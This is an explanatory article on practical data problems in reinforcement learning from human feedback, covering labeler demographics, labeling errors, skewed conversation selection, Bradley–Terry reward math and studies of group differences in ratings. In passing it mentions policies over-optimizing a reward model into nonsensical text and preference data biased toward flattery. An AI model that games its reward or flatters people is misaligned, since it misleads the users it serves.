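# Who labels, what they get wrong and which conversations they see: practical data problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback

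## How do human judgments become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it produces. People compare a language model's responses, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score meant to predict how people would judge it. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses with high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the approach in 2017 with agents that played Atari games. OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions, and soon afterwards for ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the more tactful or useful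 of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for tact or usefulness.

The people who give these judgments, called labelers, may be paid workers, experts, volunteers or users of a product. They may differ from the people the system will serve, they may make mistakes, and the conversations they see may not be representative of those the system will handle. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes all three problems as tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. Whether that is right depends on how the labels are used in training.

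### One comparison from start to finish

Developers start from a language model that can already hold a conversation. They have trained it to predict text from the web and then tuned it on examples of questions with good answers (about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe).

Suppose someone asks this model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the developer picks the conversation for labeling. The model generates two responses. Response A gives a number of days in one sentence. Response B gives the same number and adds three paragraphs on containers, reheating and food poisoning. A labeler reads both and chooses A. The conversation, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison.

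In Anthropic's early labeling interface, which Lambert reproduces, labelers used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie to mark how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Anthropic reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training, as other developers do. If the conversation goes on, it usually continues from the chosen response. The choice is only relative, so the chosen response may be the better of two wrong answers.

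Developers also prefer to collect comparisons of responses from the model being trained, or from a closely related one. Each model has its own patterns of phrasing, so comparisons of another model's responses are a less reliable guide to the quality of the trained model's responses. The data becomes less useful as training changes the model, so teams collect it in rounds. Meta collected 14 rounds for its Llama 2 models.

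The reward model is usually a copy of the tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Most developers make only one pass through the data, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

In the last stage the policy generates responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. No labeler needs to look at these responses. The policy is trying to maximize

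average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is a number that the developer sets. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that pursues its scores without restraint often ends up, as Casper and colleagues note, producing nonsensical text.

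Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It makes the same assumption about how choices relate to rewards, so any problems with the labels still affect the policy.

### What the fitted reward measures

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

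P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

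loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

Now suppose that many labelers judge the same pair and a share p of them chooses A. Write Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is

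L(Δ) = −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ)

The slope of this curve works out to σ(Δ) − p. It is zero exactly when σ(Δ) = p, that is, when the predicted share equals the observed share. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split therefore produces a gap of 0, a 60/40 split 0.41, a 75/25 split 1.10 and a 90/10 split 2.20. Most pairs get only one label, however, so p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. The scores stay finite because training is short and because the same parameters score every comparison, which in effect pools similar ones. p is therefore best read as the share of labels that favor responses like A across similar comparisons.

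The reward gap reflects how often evaluators preferred one response to another, not how strongly they preferred it. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one type of response is always worth 1 to the evaluator, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases but seems worthless in the other 60% because the evaluator overlooks its value. The evaluator's own valuations of the second type average 4, but the evaluator prefers the first type in 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward for the first type is 0.41 higher.

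Small reward gaps can have large effects once the policy trains on them. The policy that maximizes the objective exactly multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of e^(Δ/β), or (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If β = 0.1, for example, a 60/40 split among labelers multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^10, or about 58. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but it can still turn a modest majority among labelers into near-uniform behavior in the policy. It may also amplify errors in p that look harmless in the reward model.

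### Where the three problems enter

The usual textbook account of RLHF has one human, whose choices reflect one reward function plus some noise. Casper and colleagues proposed a fuller account in an appendix, with a distribution of people, a process that selects the examples, and a context in which each person gives feedback. A simplified version is enough here. Let x stand for an item to be labeled (a conversation with responses A and B), drawn from some collection D. Let h stand for a labeler, drawn from a pool H. Let v be 1 if this labeler would choose A given enough time, care and information, and 0 if the labeler would choose B. Finally, let ε be the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of that considered choice. The share of labels for A on item x is then

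p(x) = average over h in H of [(1 − ε)v + ε(1 − v)]

and the reward model minimizes

average over x in D of [−p(x) ln σ(Δ(x)) − (1 − p(x)) ln σ(−Δ(x))]

The objective is an average over the collected labels, so it depends on which conversations are chosen, which labelers are asked and how accurate their labels are. Each data problem changes one of these.

A pool of labelers who differ from the system's users changes the average over H, even if every label is accurate. If users would split evenly on the rice answers but 70% of the labelers prefer brevity, the reward model learns a gap of 0.85 in favor of A, whereas the users' own choices would have given a gap of 0.

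Labeling mistakes change the rewards that the model learns. Suppose 90% of labelers would choose response A over response B on reflection, but each label has a one in five chance of being an accidental click on the wrong response. The share for A drops from 90% to 74%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Random errors like these, which don't depend on the content of the responses, shrink the gap but preserve the order as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. Systematic errors, which favor one kind of response, can reverse the order. Suppose A is the shorter answer and 60% of labelers would choose it on reflection, but two in five of those people choose B because it looks more thorough at a glance. The share for A falls to 36%, and the reward model gives B a reward 0.58 higher than A's.

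Selection bias, a skew in which conversations get labeled, can leave p(x) correct for every item in the data, but it changes D and therefore how much each kind of conversation counts. A reward model with unlimited flexibility and plenty of labels on every kind of conversation would be unaffected, since it could match p(x) everywhere. Real reward models have limited data and fit best where the data is dense. If a conversation's propensity (its probability of receiving a label) is zero, the objective contains no term for it. The reward model will still output a score for that conversation, and the policy will still train on that score if the prompt comes up.

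These problems can also occur together. Labelers often write their own prompts, and then the choice of labelers determines part of D as well as H. The labels alone may not be enough to tell which problem is present. If 70% of labels favor A, the other 30% may come from labelers with different values, or they may be mistakes by labelers who all prefer A. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way. Casper and colleagues criticize current techniques for treating differences between evaluators as noise, which amounts to assuming that the 30% are mistakes.

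### Tractable problems and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if improved methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if only a method outside RLHF could overcome it. They say developers facing a fundamental problem should either avoid RLHF where the problem matters or compensate with other safety measures. They describe the distinction as soft.

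Casper and colleagues class all three data problems as tractable. They say developers can deal with unrepresentative labelers by "studying and improving the selection and training of evaluators", and with skewed conversations through better data curation. For simple mistakes, they propose better working conditions and quality assurance. They admit that this last case is marginal, because people will always make some mistakes, but they call it tractable because such mistakes can clearly be addressed.

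These are reasons to expect that remedies exist, but there are no figures for how much of each problem a remedy removes or what it costs. Casper and colleagues say that better practice within RLHF can alleviate many fundamental problems too. As the marginal case shows, a problem that developers can reduce but never remove may therefore be classified as either tractable or fundamental, so readers can infer little from the classification about how much of the problem will remain.

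Time and care can reduce ε, but they do not help when the labeler's considered judgment is wrong. Casper and colleagues class people's inability to evaluate performance on difficult tasks well as a fundamental limit. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Such labels are not labeling errors in the sense used above, because the same person would give them again.

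Better recruitment has a similar limit. A perfectly representative pool still yields one p(x) for each comparison, and so one reward for everybody. If the population splits 60/40, careful sampling ensures that the reward model favors the majority's preference, but this still leaves 40% of people unrepresented. Casper and colleagues list it as a fundamental limit that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and cite early projects in which agreement rates ran from 63% to 77%. In their appendix, they add that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general rather than RLHF in particular. That seems at odds with their definition of a fundamental limit, because it is unclear that leaving RLHF would help.

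Money also limits which conversations get labeled. Casper and colleagues regard the tradeoff between cost and quality as unavoidable. Long conversations cost more to label because they take longer to read. A company can save money by collecting free feedback from its product's users, but that data may be biased or even poisoned. The same budget also has to pay for wider recruitment and more careful labeling. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. At five dollars a label, that sum buys one judgment on each of 100,000 comparisons, or five judgments on each of 20,000. The second plan gives a far better estimate of p(x) for each comparison but covers only a fifth as many comparisons.

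### Human labels beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons were central to the InstructGPT recipe but are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers reward correctness directly. Elsewhere they often use an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a person. Lambert estimates that this costs less than a cent per judgment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's reinforcement learning as using a weighted mix of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them.

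The share of the mix that still comes from human comparisons is not public. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no quantities. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists user interactions, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from the company's own models. It has no separate entry for human comparisons. Lambert reports that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that people in the industry widely see human data as a major technical advantage.

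Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Calling human data low-bias seems generous, because Lambert also warns that preference data is systematically biased toward long answers, flattery and particular kinds of formatting.

The Bradley–Terry method is still in everyday use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a reward model with the standard loss to predict which of two websites people would prefer, given a record of an AI system's attempts to use each site. It also tested an off-the-shelf AI judge on the same task and measured the judge's accuracy by how often it agreed with the human choices. A developer who selects an AI judge by that measure still relies on the human labels and the people who gave them.

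## Who are the labelers, and how are they chosen?

The fullest public accounts of whom developers hired as labelers, and how, are in four papers from 2020 to 2022. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it made InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons that is still widely used. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that backs its answers with evidence from web searches.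 The models are long out of date, so the papers are best read as history.

### What the published surveys show

| Labelers | Survey replies | Nationality or residence | White | Largest age group | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 20–29 (43%) | about 85% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 25–34 (47%) | 89% |
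| Bai and colleagues, general workers | 115 | US-based | 82% | 35–44 (34%) | 64% |
| Bai and colleagues, select workers | 28 | About half from the same US pool | 68% | 35–44 (43%) | 71% |
| Glaese and colleagues | Percentages only | UK residents | 81% | 25–34 (37%) | 100% |

Anthropic's select workers were a group of about 30 people to whom it regularly sent high-priority tasks. Most respondents in every group had a degree, and few were old. Nobody in OpenAI's two surveys or among Anthropic's select workers was 65 or over. The groups otherwise had little in common. Americans and Filipinos made up three quarters of the respondents in the summarization project, whereas everyone who judged Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom.

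Some of these percentages rest on very few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and 19 answered the survey. The nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. If so, the nationality of the other 22 contractors is unknown, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis together could make up anywhere from 20% to 75% of the 40. More than half of the respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published categories include no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest one.

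Casper and colleagues summarize the InstructGPT team as roughly 50% Filipino and Bangladeshi and roughly 50% aged 25 to 34. The survey figures are 44% and 47%, so the first is a little high, and neither covers the whole team. Their summary of Anthropic's labelers is more misleading. They write that the company hired a 68% white group from an initial population that was 82% white. Both percentages are right (the 68% is 19 of 28 people), but the smaller group was not simply selected from the larger one. About half of the select workers came through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, while the general workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small tasks for small payments. The lower white share may reflect who works on Upwork rather than any choice Anthropic made among MTurk workers.

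At least in the United States, labelers differed from the public more in education than in ethnicity. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from a related Anthropic project, compared census figures with data on 324 American crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses. White people made up 79% of the workers and 75.8% of the population, but 66% of the workers had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the population. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its chatbot, reported that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its crowdworkers and that the crowdworkers might not "be fully reflective of the user base".

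### How each hiring step narrows the pool

The first step is choosing a platform. OpenAI hired through Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, and for the summarization project also through Lionbridge, another labeling service. Anthropic limited its MTurk recruitment to workers in the United States with the site's "Masters" qualification. It had tried international workers, but its researchers thought the quality was considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. The restriction excluded most of the world. DeepMind admitted only native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree.

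A platform's membership can skew a labeler pool even when researchers want variety. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of inputs designed to fool AI models, recruited fluent English speakers through the research platform Prolific. Its participants were disproportionately young, few were citizens of Asian countries, and most of their languages were Germanic, Romance or Slavic.

Then comes a screening test. For InstructGPT, OpenAI assessed applicants in four ways:

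- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model outputs
- how well they wrote responses to sensitive prompts, on a scale of 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing. They added the last question because, for legal reasons, they could not hire people by demographic group. Other developers that employ their labelers may also be unable to use quotas to make them more representative.

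Screening applicants by agreement can substantially change a team's makeup. Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, and members of the first agree with the researchers on 80% of items while members of the second agree on 70%. On a 20-item test with a pass mark of 15, about 80% of the first group and 42% of the second will pass, so the first group will make up 66% of the team. On a 100-item test with a pass mark of 75, the pass rates are 91% and 16%, and the first group's share rises to 85%. The longer test skews the team further because it measures each applicant's rate of agreement more accurately.

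A pass mark, like the labels themselves, cannot tell carelessness from different values, so the test may remove a view that some users share.

OpenAI wanted labelers in its summarization project to agree with its researchers because the two groups had understood quality differently in earlier work. The model from that work wrote summaries that the labelers rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers to make more comparisons than they could make themselves. They kept applicants who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

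That reasoning is harder to apply to a general assistant. The InstructGPT prompts covered far more kinds of task and sometimes touched on controversial subjects, where there is no special reason to think the researchers are right. Casper and colleagues see "a clear selection effect" in OpenAI's procedure. Stiennon and colleagues had themselves written that, for tasks on which people may disagree about the desired behavior, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect.

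There is little evidence that strict screening helped. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers who agreed with the researchers less often, the reward model did not become more accurate, although all of these workers had already passed the entry threshold. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second team from the same vendors without a screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labelers, and both teams preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. So the test may have changed the team's judgments less than the arithmetic above would allow. But because both teams came from the same vendors, the comparison cannot show how people those vendors never reach would have judged.

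Anthropic selected workers by reading samples of their conversations with the model, without an agreement test. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Selecting workers this way allows more disagreement about which response is better, but it still favors people who are comfortable writing long and varied messages in English.

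DeepMind's test was narrower. Raters first completed five to ten practice tasks with the right answers explained, and Glaese and colleagues then used data only from those who got at least 75% of the comprehension checks right. For the preference task, the checks were examples that the researchers thought anyone who had understood the instructions would get right. Such a check is less likely to exclude people for their values than a test on sensitive speech, though the researchers still decide which cases have a clear answer.

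### What the instructions decide

Written instructions shape the labels of everyone who passes the screening. OpenAI told the contractors labeling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rate one response higher in training and the other higher in evaluation only because the instructions had changed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

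Sparrow's raters applied some of the researchers' value judgments directly. DeepMind divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice and not claiming to have feelings, and asked raters whether a conversation broke a particular rule. The researchers had based the rules on published work on harmful language and input from a company lawyer. A rater who thought a chatbot should give financial advice had no way to say so in this task, but could still favor such an answer in the separate preference comparisons.

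Anthropic gave workers the most freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But it told them that lying isn't helpful, and in its longer instructions it asked them to be suspicious of web links and statistics. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice" and reported that no public research had measured its effects.

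### Why a few people supply most of the labels

Selection continues after hiring. In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed, discussed some of them on video calls, and fired the weakest performers. Over months, a team managed this way will probably come to judge more like its supervisors. The InstructGPT researchers deliberately kept their team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time workers.

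At Anthropic, the workers partly selected themselves, because some did far more tasks than others. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. They assessed only these workers for promotion, and the ones they approved became the MTurk half of the select group. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, about 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

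Labelers influence the reward model in proportion to the number of labels they supply. If 20 of 140 workers supply 80% of the labels in equal parts, and the other 120 supply the rest in equal parts, each of the 20 counts 24 times as much as each of the 120. By a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 140 workers then provide about as much information about the wider population as 31 equally active ones. If 14 of the 20 prefer longer answers and the other 120 split evenly, 53% of the workers prefer longer answers, but 66% of the labels go to the longer answer. The fitted reward gap between longer and shorter answers is then 0.66, compared with 0.11 if every worker counted equally.

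The survey figures above show how many labelers belong to each group, but not how many labels each group produced. OpenAI and Anthropic made their surveys anonymous, which was fair to the workers but means that nobody can match the answers to the labels. Even if the labelers were perfectly balanced across groups, we therefore wouldn't know whose preferences dominate the data.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

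By 2026 much of the demand had shifted to people with professional skills. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. AI companies wanted something like the automatic checks that work for code, so they have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed lists of what makes a financial analysis or an advertisement good.

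When a specialist writes a list of criteria, an AI judge can apply it to any number of responses, whereas a comparison covers only two. One specialist's opinion about what makes a good contract or diagnosis may therefore influence far more of the training than one worker's choice between two answers did in 2022.

Several companies supply these workers. Scale AI and Surge AI provided many of the people whose ratings shaped ChatGPT and similar assistants. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and was valued at $10 billion in 2025. The company says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

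Advertised pay varies widely. Anthropic's red-teaming rates in 2022 came to roughly $15 to $20 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour in October 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026 was $300 an hour on Surge AI and $24 on Volga Partners, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally by the job-board site AITraining.jobs. Annual earnings also depend on how many hours of work are available.

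Those hours can be unpredictable. The Phoenix feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer who had lost work to AI. After an AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was canceled. Mercor's next offer gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory video call on a Sunday evening.

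The people who accept such terms are not a random sample of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a hard job market. Hiring specialists should reduce labeling errors, since a lawyer will judge a legal answer with fewer mistakes than a layperson. But it probably also makes the labelers even less like the general public, who ask legal questions too and may care more about whether they can understand the answer.

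Some labelers still do general rating work. On her second project, Katya rated chatbots' conversations with real users on criteria such as how well the chatbots followed instructions and whether their tone was right. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. They could have judged better which tone suited them, but Mercor's contractors supplied the labels.

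### What developers disclose now

The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned earlier describe labelers only in broad categories, so a reader cannot repeat the kind of check made above on the InstructGPT team. That check requires headcounts, response rates and selection criteria.

The workers often cannot supply the missing information. Managers on Katya's first project called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. Most of the workers in the Phoenix feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. When a supplier recruits and monitors the labelers, the developer may also know less about them than OpenAI's researchers knew about the 40 people in their chat room.

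Academic papers can be just as uninformative. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) answers a standard checklist question about its labelers' demographics by saying that the researchers did not collect them. It then cites 2018 figures for MTurk as a whole (75% of workers in the United States, 16% in India), which don't show who labeled the data for a paper published seven years later.

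Casper and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies disclose more about how they carry out RLHF, so that outsiders can audit it. For labelers, the most useful additions would be the share of labels from the most active workers, the pass mark for agreement with staff, and the full instructions. These would be easy to produce and wouldn't identify individual workers. They would show how much the reward model reflects the judgment of a few very active workers, and how much it reflects that of the researchers who chose them.

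## Does it matter who the labelers are?

Knowing who labeled a dataset is useful only if different labelers would have produced a different model. Critics of RLHF who think they would have often treat three separate claims as one: that social groups judge the same responses differently, that models trained on those judgments behave differently, and that the leanings of models already in use come from their labelers. A survey of labelers can test the first claim. Testing the second requires a training experiment, and establishing the third requires ruling out other sources of a model's leanings.

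### How differently groups judge the same responses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses. Each participant saw five prompts with one response each, and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotypically biased, sensitive, emotionally aware and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, about three raters per response.

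The researchers used gender-related keywords to pick the prompts, many of which came from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. One was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from an open model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy. Men and women probably disagree more about these unusual exchanges than about everyday ones, such as advice on storing rice.

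The researchers then estimated how each trait was related to the ratings, holding the other traits constant. These are the differences that reached statistical significance:

| Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 21% lower than women |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives 28% higher than liberals; Black participants 58% higher than white participants |
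| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black participants 44% higher than white participants |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51–60 41% lower than people aged 18–30 |

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any measure, and neither did centrists and liberals. Several other groups were so small that the study was unlikely to detect a difference. Middle Eastern and North African participants, like Black participants, had 44% higher odds on emotional awareness, but there were only 23 Middle Eastern and North African participants, and their result was not significant.

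Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses "18% less toxic", but the figure refers to odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If 40% of women call a response toxic, odds 18% lower mean that about 35% of otherwise similar men do. The analysis tested 70 differences and found seven significant, though three or four would probably have been significant even if the groups were identical. The difference between men and women on toxicity does not survive a strict correction for the number of tests (the Bonferroni method). Three differences clearly do: men's ratings of stereotypical bias, Black participants' ratings of sensitivity, and ratings of helpfulness by people in their fifties.

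These results are also hard to apply to RLHF because reward models usually learn from comparisons, not ratings of single responses. If men rated every response slightly less toxic than women did, both groups would still put any two responses in the same order, and their comparisons would produce the same reward model. The differences in the table are average shifts of this kind, so they don't show whether men and women would choose different responses.

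Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with each other, so no single member could have represented the group's view. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity, it was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants.

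### What happens when each group trains its own model

Ali and colleagues then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They paired higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones and trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. For toxicity, they compared training on women's ratings with training on men's. For emotional awareness, they compared liberals' ratings with conservatives', and white participants' with Black participants'. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated everything on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

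Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. In each comparison, the two groups' models did not differ significantly on the quality they had not been trained on.

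The size of these effects relative to the overall effect of training varies. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of that. It raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half of that.

Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that stricter raters separate good responses from mediocre ones more sharply. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which judged the models, may apply a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of white liberals. In that case, a model that had learned perfectly what Black participants value would still lose points. The researchers checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses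 and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask members of each group to rate the model trained on that group's labels. The experiment therefore shows that the labels changed the models, but not whether each group got a model it liked better.

It is also somewhat uncertain whether group membership caused the change. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random, so two groups' training sets contained partly different responses as well as different opinions. The study had 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Any two sets of that size would train slightly different models, even if both came from the same demographic group. The agreement across seven models doesn't rule this out, because all seven were trained on the same ratings. None of the study's four training experiments includes the natural control, which is to split one group in half at random,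 train a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

The same study tested choices unrelated to who the labelers are, and most of them mattered more than the labelers' gender. The differences below are all on the judge's toxicity scale.

| Change in the training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
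| A five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Ali and colleagues tested it against DPO on a combined goal of low toxicity and high emotional awareness.

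The results on disagreement are the most relevant here, because a developer who collects several labels per item must decide what to do when they conflict. Keeping every rating as a separate training example reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings of each response reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with a majority vote, 0.146 with one rater's answer for each response, and 0.039 with only the responses on which all raters agreed.

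The researchers conclude that voting suppresses minority perspectives and that keeping them makes models safer, but an average also hides who dissented, and it worked about as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the benefit comes from preserving a sense of degree, which an average does. With three raters and five possible answers, all three will often differ, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The "majority" was therefore often just one rater's opinion, which would explain why voting did little better than taking one rater's answer. Training only on unanimous ratings did poorly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, which left only around 260 to train on.

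For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss gives a clearer reason to keep every label. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, training on all their labels pushes the reward gap between the two toward 0.41. If the developer asks three people about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 65% of the time and the gap rises to 0.61. With large panels, A wins almost always. Voting therefore exaggerates the majority's view in the reward model, and training the policy then exaggerates it further. This holds whoever the labelers are, and keeping labels that are already paid for costs nothing extra.

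### Why demographics predict individual labels so poorly

If groups differ on average, a labeler's traits should help predict their labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five existing datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The datasets also included each rater's age, gender, race and education.

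The researchers trained a language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) to predict how a given person would rate a given text. It had the same kind of architecture as a reward model, with an output layer that predicts a rating. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's four traits, an ID number for the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points so that they could detect small differences.

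When the raters had appeared in training and only the texts were new, the traits improved the predictions somewhat and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID number did not improve them substantially further. When the raters were new, the traits hardly helped.

To find out why the traits had helped with familiar raters, the researchers compared people who had a common combination of traits with people whose combination was unique in the data. In the intimacy dataset, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 without a college degree. The improvement was largest for people with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for people with common ones. The model had apparently used the traits to identify individual raters, so it learned how those people rate texts but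 very little about how women or graduates do.

This evidence is limited to tasks that involved rating single texts and to raters living in the United States. The data also did not record political views, which were among the traits that mattered in Ali and colleagues' study. The wider literature is divided. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse.

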